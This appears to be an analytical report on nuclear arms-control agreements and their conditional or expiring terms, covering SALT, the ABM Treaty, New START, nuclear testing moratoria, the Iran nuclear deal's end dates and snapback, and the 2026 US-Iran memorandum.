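The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. An official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the Interim Agreement "a holding action".

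The *Interim Agreement*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to retire an older launcher for every one it added above 656 and 740 respectively. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and similar means, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide its weapons from them. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted several to a missile.

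The delegations also made statements that the other side did not accept. The Soviet Union said that America's NATO allies could have nine modern missile submarines, and that it would claim a matching increase if the allies built more. This was an escalator clause like those in the London naval treaties, but the Americans rejected it twice. Britain and France stayed within nine for the next five years, so the two sides never had to settle the disagreement. The United States announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile after the Soviet delegation refused to agree on one. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which exceeded the American limit, and the United States conceded that this broke no agreed term.

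The Interim Agreement was due to lapse on 3 October 1977. Ten days earlier, with a successor treaty unfinished, the United States declared that it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union made a similar declaration. The two declarations kept the limits in place without a signature or a vote in Congress. The United States gave up little, since it had no plans for more silos. Both countries could also keep monitoring by satellite, because neither needed the other's consent to do so.

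Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several warheads or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, which never entered into force. Each government nevertheless said it would comply as long as the other did (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but as president he kept to this policy. He did so even after 31 December 1985, when the treaty would have expired had it been in force (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*).

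Each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. In 1984 and 1985 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations, and in June 1985 he added the condition that it actively pursue arms reductions at the Geneva talks. The Soviet government replied that he was "crawling" out of the treaty instead of renouncing it (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). In May 1986 Reagan announced that American plans would depend on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. That November the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 when its Air Force armed another bomber with cruise missiles.

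The informal limits lasted almost nine years after the Interim Agreement expired. The United States abandoned them when they began to constrain a programme it wanted. By 1986, it could continue the programme and stay within the limits only by retiring other weapons. Even then, Reagan said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union kept to the limits for the time being.

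### The ABM Treaty and the five-year condition

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The negotiators reasoned that if one country defended all its territory, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty had unlimited duration, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause.

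The United States was accepting a permanent limit on defences in exchange for a five-year limit on offensive missiles. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, tried to link the two limits in a statement reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. He said that if the two countries did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive arms within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", and "should that occur", the United States would have a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty.

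Five years passed without such an agreement, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Smith's statement had only warned that the United States might use its right to withdraw, so it was not an end date that would take effect automatically. The government also had little reason to withdraw in 1977. Congress had already shut down the only American missile defence site, in North Dakota, after a few months of full operation, while the Soviet Union still had one around Moscow. Leaving would have freed the Soviet Union to expand its defences and endangered the SALT II talks, in which the two governments had agreed on the main numbers in 1974. In November 1977 they completed the treaty's first five-year review and agreed that it had worked effectively and needed no amendment, according to Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America*. No treaty with fuller limits on offensive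 arms took effect until December 1994.

The parties handled complaints in a joint commission that could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The hardest case was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983. It stood deep inland, where the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet Union denied a violation until 1989, when it admitted one and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could have called this a material breach and left the treaty, but it pressed for a correction instead.

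On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left six months later. In the notice, he cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and groups as the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal, without mentioning the 1972 condition or accusing Russia of anything. The withdrawal clause let the United States judge for itself whether such events had occurred. Within days of the withdrawal, workers broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had prohibited, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

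Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty "a mistake" but said that it did not feel threatened. But when the Russian parliament approved START II in 2000, it had made Russia's commitment to that treaty, which banned land-based missiles with several warheads, depend on the ABM Treaty. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The immediate loss was small because START II had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented a series of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

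### New START and its inspections

START I was signed in 1991 and entered into force in 1994 with a 15-year term. It expired on 5 December 2009, before the United States and Russia had finished its successor, New START. They promised to keep cooperating in the spirit of the treaty, and neither used the gap to expand its forces. But American monitors left the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they had watched the gates since 1988, and neither side had a right under START to inspect the other's bases in the period before New START entered into force.

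That treaty, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave the parties seven years to meet its limits. The table below lists those limits and the last figures both sides exchanged, for September 2022.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

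Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts told them how many warheads it carried, and the inspectors then counted the objects on its front end. The hosts could cover these objects to protect the design.

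A few such checks go a long way. If a fraction q of a country's missiles carry undeclared warheads and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten checks a year, a country that cheats on a fifth of its missiles has an 89 per cent chance of being caught within the year. If it cheats on only one in twenty, the chance is 40 per cent in the first year and 79 per cent over three. Satellites cannot replace these checks, because a country with 400 missiles could add a warhead to each without building any new launchers for a satellite to see.

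New START had a ten-year term, and the parties could extend it by up to five years. They agreed on the full five on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. The pandemic had stopped inspections in March 2020. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia did not withdraw, and promised to respect the treaty's caps.

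New START had no clause allowing suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, but no court could rule on it. In response, the United States stopped sending its own data and notifications. Both sides said they still observed the treaty's numerical limits, so Russia had in effect suspended only the means of checking them. The State Department's compliance report of January 2025 concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. With 18 inspections a year, the United States would have had a much firmer basis for that judgement.

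### After 5 February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after its expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded to an Axios report that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. He said he found it "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). The United States and the Soviet Union had made a very similar informal extension in 1977, when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired.

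Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that prolonging New START would not have helped the United States even if it had been legally possible, since the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). The treaty allowed only one extension, so a further one would have required an amendment or a new treaty. The reciprocal promise Putin offered would have required neither. The better argument against his offer is that it included no inspections and would have limited the American response to China's growing arsenal for a year. But a year is short compared with the time it takes to build new missiles, and either side could have abandoned the promise at once if the other broke it.

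Russia had practical reasons to want the limits. The United States had more missiles and bombers in service, and many of its missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold. It had also disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with the treaty, and could reopen them. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, probably meant this spare capacity when he blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026)).

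Neither country now has to tell the other what it deploys, so figures for the period since February are outside estimates. When the treaty expired, experts estimated that each had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads out of roughly 4,000, according to Fox News. The deployed figure exceeds the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Crews can later remove extra warheads from a missile, so this kind of increase is easier to reverse than the battleship construction of the 1930s. It would be harder for each government to confirm that the other had removed them.

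Talks on a replacement have been slow to start. In February, American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed that talks should begin soon, and the two militaries restored a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September, Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 20 October, he called the lack of any legal framework extremely dangerous (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

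Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China and Russia said that the three had reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and did not commit to cutting their arsenals (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*).

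The main obstacle to a new treaty is disagreement over which countries to include. The United States wants China to join, while Russia wants Britain and France to accept limits too. China has little incentive to join because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes. A new American-Russian treaty could address this with an escalator clause, like those in the London naval treaties, tied to the size of China's arsenal. Because the United States insists on China's participation from the start, China's refusal also blocks limits on Russia.

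### Two conditional halts to nuclear testing

Governments have also promised to stop testing nuclear weapons on condition that others do. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing, but might resume if the United States and Britain continued. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks were to open, and to renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and all three countries then stopped. When his last extension ran out at the end of 1959, he declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice first. By then the Soviet Union had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

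France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and cited the French tests among its reasons. It exploded a bomb the next day and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had evidently started while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. The moratorium had no notice period, and the Soviet Union gained several months by preparing in secret.

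Congress set conditions for a longer halt in October 1992, shortly after the last American nuclear test to date. The law stopped all testing for nine months, then allowed a small number of tests, mainly to check weapons' safety, until 30 September 1996. After that date it prohibited American tests, but the prohibition would end if any foreign state conducted a test. The law did not specify who would certify that a foreign test had occurred. President Clinton chose not to conduct any of the permitted tests.

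India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which met the condition and ended the statutory ban less than two years after it began. The law had no provision for reviving the ban. The United States has nevertheless carried out no nuclear explosions since, and successive governments kept to a voluntary moratorium even after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They had little to gain from testing. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests, more than all other countries combined, and now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion.

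That restraint came into doubt in October 2025, shortly after Russia tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and later statements by his officials did not resolve the question. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump also claimed that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing, and said he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't (MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026)). A year later Washington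 had still not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

"On an equal basis" works like an escalator clause, and the president certifies what other countries are doing. Putin has said that Russia will test only if the United States does so first. If each side believes the other has started testing, each will consider its condition met even if neither has tested. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, which would let them catch up with American knowledge.

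The evidence behind the American complaint is hard to assess. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denies (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). A country can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, where it shakes the surrounding rock much less than it would in a tight shaft. On 30 September 2026 the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads imitated such a blast with chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, to get better at detecting low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the allegation against China.

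The test-ban treaty's international monitoring network already operates, although the treaty is not in force. Its several hundred stations are in states that agreed to host them, but they can detect a test in a country that does not cooperate. Once in force, the treaty would also let inspectors visit the site of a suspected test to look for radioactive gas and signs of a cavity. It cannot enter into force unless both the United States and China ratify it.

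## The Iran nuclear deal: expiry dates, snapback and the talks of 2026

Iran's July 2015 nuclear deal combined clauses that most earlier agreements had used separately. Its limits on Iran's nuclear work had end dates, and international inspectors decided when Iran had earned its first relief from sanctions. A snapback clause would restore lifted UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a political agreement, not a treaty, and had no withdrawal clause. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously on 20 July, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records.

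### The limits and their end dates

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, raise this share to 3–5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a bomb.

Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and dispose of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium before receiving sanctions relief, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore 2015), whose team of writers included both supporters and opponents of the deal. The IAEA certified Iran's main steps on 16 January 2016, called Implementation Day, and its report triggered the relief (Arms Control Association, *JCPOA at a glance*). The inspectors could certify these steps quickly because doing so mostly meant counting machines and weighing material at known sites.

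The restrictions lasted for different lengths of time. The UN's own restrictions ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, and the nuclear limits generally ran from Implementation Day.

| Restriction | Term | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on trade in missile technology | 8 years | October 2023 |
| Resolution 2231, including snapback | 10 years | October 2025 |
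| At most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at the Natanz plant | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
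| Additional Protocol, and a ban on certain weapons-design work | No end date | None |

Negotiators judged the limits largely by breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A rough estimate is

t = W / (n × s),

where W is the enrichment work needed, n is the number of centrifuges and s is the work that each does in a year. Starting from natural uranium, W is about 5,000 in the units that engineers use, and Iran's first-generation machines do about one unit a year each. At that rate 5,060 of them need about a year, which matches Samore's estimate for the deal's first decade. He put breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The same number of centrifuges five times as productive would need only about ten weeks, so the limits on advanced models mattered as much as the number of machines.

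The stock limit mattered because uranium that is already enriched needs less further work to reach weapons grade. The limit was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to 3.67 per cent. That amount contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a first bomb.

From the eleventh year, Iran could install limited numbers of better centrifuges. Samore's contributors disagreed over whether this would cut breakout time to a few months or a few weeks by the fifteenth year. After that, the deal would no longer limit how much uranium Iran enriched or to what level.

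The deal also set a default for disputes about access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection even by voting together. Critics wanted access at any time because the full process could take 24 days, which might be long enough to clean up a small workshop, although hiding all trace of uranium is much harder.

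### Transition Day and the Broader Conclusion

The deal deferred some sanctions relief until Transition Day, when the European Union was to lift most of its remaining sanctions and the American administration was to ask Congress to repeal those it had until then only waived. Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which it was applying provisionally. According to Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA reported the "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use.

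This finding covers all of a state's nuclear material, whereas under ordinary safeguards the IAEA can usually vouch only for what the state has declared. The agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or misused declared plants, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, because otherwise inspectors cannot look widely enough. They compare the state's declarations with samples, satellite images, trade records and what they see on visits, and pursue any inconsistency. This usually takes years, even in countries that nobody suspects of wanting a bomb, and the agency reconsiders the finding every year. By the early 2020s, it had reached this finding for just over half of the states with both agreements in force.

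Iran was a particularly hard case. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of work relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared.

Transition Day would come on a fixed date or when the inspectors reached the Broader Conclusion, whichever was earlier, so Iran could get relief sooner by satisfying the inspectors but did not have to satisfy them to get it. If the drafters had chosen the later date, the inspectors could have delayed relief for as long as they had doubts. Samore reports that some opponents wanted to go further and make the deal's duration depend on verified changes in Iranian behaviour. Iran would then have risked being bound until the other side agreed to end the arrangement, as Cuba is at Guantánamo Bay.

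The IAEA never reached the Broader Conclusion for Iran. On 18 October 2023 the UN's missile restrictions expired automatically, but the European Union and Britain kept their own sanctions, which would end only if governments voted to remove them. Both cited Iran's breaches of the deal.

### How snapback works

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions. *Resolution 2231* (2015) ended them once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps under the deal. Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran cheated later, so Western governments wanted a way to restore the old ones without a vote that either could block.

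Paragraph 11 of the resolution does this by changing what the Council votes on. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", as quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions apply again when the 30 days end.

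A draft needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. Because this draft would continue sanctions relief, a veto restores the sanctions, whereas in an ordinary vote on new sanctions a veto blocks them. One permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back against the wishes of the other fourteen. Russia and China could not prevent this, because there would be no sanctions resolution to veto.

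The state making the complaint also judges whether Iran's failure is significant. Britain argued in 2025 that the process required only its notification, but according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025), a state must first refer the issue through the deal's dispute procedure. Complaints went to the participants' commission and then, if necessary, to ministers or an advisory board, a process that normally took at least 35 days. Only a complainant that was still dissatisfied could notify the Council.

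A permanent member of the Security Council could easily restore the sanctions, but the snapback clause provided no smaller penalty. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part. A government that used snapback against a minor breach therefore risked losing the remaining limits and inspections.

Snapback also expired in October 2025, more than five years before the main limits on enrichment were due to end. Samore notes that the American administration expected snapback to last another five years under an unpublished political agreement among the six powers. Extending it would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed despite the earlier promise.

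### The American exit and the failed attempt of 2020

The United States did not need snapback to restore its own sanctions. A 2015 US law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate". Donald Trump refused to certify this in October 2017, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. According to Samore's later foreword, his objections included the deal's end dates and its failure to stop Iran from developing long-range missiles.

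American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, or the sanctions would return. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore the sanctions. Foreign companies doing business with Iran also faced penalties and loss of access to the American financial system, so many European firms left Iran although their governments still supported the deal. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day that spring to less than a million barrels a day about a year later.

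Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for about a year, hoping that Europe would make up for some of its losses. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its uranium stockpile and the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April. Iran called these steps lawful because the deal let a party cut back on its commitments if others failed to meet theirs. Most of the early steps were easy to reverse, since Iran could store centrifuges and ship out uranium, but its engineers kept what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

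The deal's first end date, the expiry of the arms restrictions in October 2020, led to another dispute. That August the United States asked the Security Council to extend the restrictions, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. On 20 August it tried to invoke snapback instead, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant although it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared in September that the old sanctions were back, but hardly any other government accepted this, and the arms restrictions expired in October. President Biden's administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

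Resolution 2231 gave the power to trigger snapback to the deal's participants. It named the United States as one and did not say how a state would lose that status, so the text supported the American argument better than the reaction suggests. But Trump had spent two years saying that the United States had ended its participation. No court could decide the matter, and the other governments settled it in practice by refusing to act on the notice.

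### Europe invokes snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had threatened to use snapback for years, but they hoped to revive the deal and feared that Iran would respond by expelling inspectors or leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the summer of 2025 they had less to lose by using it. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on 22 June. Inspectors then lost access to those sites. The Europeans also had little time left, because snapback would lapse when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, and Russia was due to chair the Security Council that month.

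The Europeans notified the Council on 28 August and offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans wanted to see inspectors at work.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for the draft, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the Europeans did not need to veto it.

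Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. The proposal failed on 26 September by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France's representative said Iran had not met even the minimal demand of disclosing the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Slovenia opposed the draft because it thought an extension should come with exact conditions. Russia replied that Iran had already made serious progress on the conditions the Europeans had set. The extension would have tested the Cairo agreement at fairly low risk, provided it also extended the power to use snapback. But once the current notice lapsed, the Europeans would have had to trust the Council to let them start again.

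Western governments hold that the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September 2025, New York time. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the attempt to restore them null and void, and Russia's representative told the Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Iran and Russia argue that the Europeans had failed to keep the deal and had not followed the proper procedure. Russia and China also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, as scheduled.

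The dispute continued in the summer of 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Russia objected to a Council meeting on the subject because it considered the item closed. The Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead, and vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. France told the Council that Iran now had to suspend all enrichment, which is stricter than the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit Iran accepted in 2015. Under the Russian view, Iran has no obligation to suspend enrichment.

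The Europeans have the stronger argument on the wording of paragraph 11, which depends only on what the complaining state believes. They could also point out that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. But sanctions work only when governments stop ships, freeze money and refuse sales. A snapback clause could take away Russia's and China's power to veto the sanctions without making either country enforce them.

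### Did the end dates only postpone the danger?

Opponents in 2015 objected that Iran could comply fully and still come close to having a bomb, because it could legally build a large enrichment industry once the limits expired. Samore and his contributors thought Iran was more likely to expand gradually than to make a sudden dash for a bomb, since its declared plants would remain vulnerable to attack. Other countries might also be reluctant to restore sanctions on a state that had complied for 15 years. If Iran's aims stayed the same, the deal would give it money and legitimacy while it waited for the limits to expire.

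Fearon described this difficulty with rising powers. Everyone could see from the timetable that Iran's position would improve from the eleventh year, and nothing committed Iran to settle for what it had at that point. A government that expected the worst from Iran could therefore see leaving early as sensible.

Supporters of the deal replied that nobody had offered a permanent one. Under the interim agreement of November 2013, the final limits were to last for a set period, after which Iran would be treated like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Iran had resisted sanctions for nearly a decade and would hardly have accepted permanent limits that no other member faced. Supporters also warned that if Washington rejected a deal its partners had accepted, the countries enforcing the sanctions would become less united. They therefore thought it fair to compare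 the deal with no limits at all. Fifteen years would also give Iran's politics time to change, though nobody could guarantee it.

Nobody can prove that a longer deal was unavailable in 2015, because the United States never offered enough to find out what Iran would have demanded in return. Later events are evidence against the idea that leaving the deal would produce better terms. The most pessimistic of Samore's contributors expected a breakout time of a few weeks by 2031. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, put it at one or two weeks. By the summer of 2026 France was telling the Council that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA reckons a first bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium at that level, so Iran's stockpile would be enough for nine or ten bombs after further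 enrichment. The original timetable would still have limited Iran to 300 kilograms at 3.67 per cent.

Opponents can answer that Iran moved so quickly because the deal had let it keep its centrifuges and continue some research. They can also point out that the bombing of June 2025 stopped enrichment, which sanctions alone had failed to do. However, the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes that key materials and technology survived the strikes. The end dates may have been too early, but the deal collapsed before any of its limits on enrichment expired.

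### The war of 2026 and the sixty-day memorandum

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were negotiating. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. A ceasefire began on 8 April.

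On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding named after Islamabad. According to The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026), it declared an "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations and committed the two countries to reach a final deal "in maximum 60 days extendable with mutual consent". Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the negotiations. It also agreed to clear mines from the strait and let ships through without charge for 60 days. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that American officials who read out the draft said Iran would at minimum have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

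Relief through waivers gave Iran little reassurance, because waivers had made it easy for Trump to restore sanctions in 2018. Other benefits depended on a final deal. According to NDTV's *US-Iran Ceasefire Pact Expires Today. Will War Resume Again?*, the United States would have to end its naval blockade within 30 days of reaching one and then begin work on a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion.

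Dilution would also have been much easier for Iran to reverse than shipping the uranium abroad. Mixing 400 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67 per cent would have produced about eight tonnes, some forty times what Iran could keep under the 2015 limit. Turning it back into material for bombs would have taken time, but Iran would still have had a large stock of partly enriched uranium.

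The memorandum named the IAEA to supervise the dilution, but the agency had no inspectors at the sites. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the Council that summer that the IAEA had lost track of activity at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The agency believed it could not recover the missing knowledge, including how many centrifuges Iran had made. Even if Iran now kept to every limit, inspectors could not be sure it had declared everything it had.

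Each side judged whether the other was complying with the truce itself. They disagreed almost at once over whether they had signed a permanent peace or a temporary ceasefire. The United States opened a shipping lane through the strait outside Iranian control, which Iran called a violation, according to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*. Iran attacked ships using the lane. On 8 July, three weeks into the memorandum, American forces bombed Iran and Trump declared the ceasefire over, according to Trend's *Tehran says 60-day deadline under US-Iran memorandum no longer valid*. Iran then struck American facilities in several neighbouring countries.

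The 60 days ended on 17 August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the planned negotiations had not taken place and that neither government had announced an extension. The Saudi broadcaster Al Arabiya reported that the two governments had agreed to one, but the Iranian foreign ministry appeared to contradict this. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the period was irrelevant because American violations had prevented the talks from starting. He also said the 60 days applied only to the negotiations, not to the memorandum itself.

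The wording partly supports him. A "permanent" end to the fighting should not lapse because talks on another subject run late, and the text set no separate date for resuming the war. But the free passage of ships was limited to 60 days, and a final deal was supposed to confirm the peace. The drafters had not settled what would remain in force without one. By mid-August this question mattered little, because the fighting had already made most of the memorandum irrelevant.

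### The talks since August

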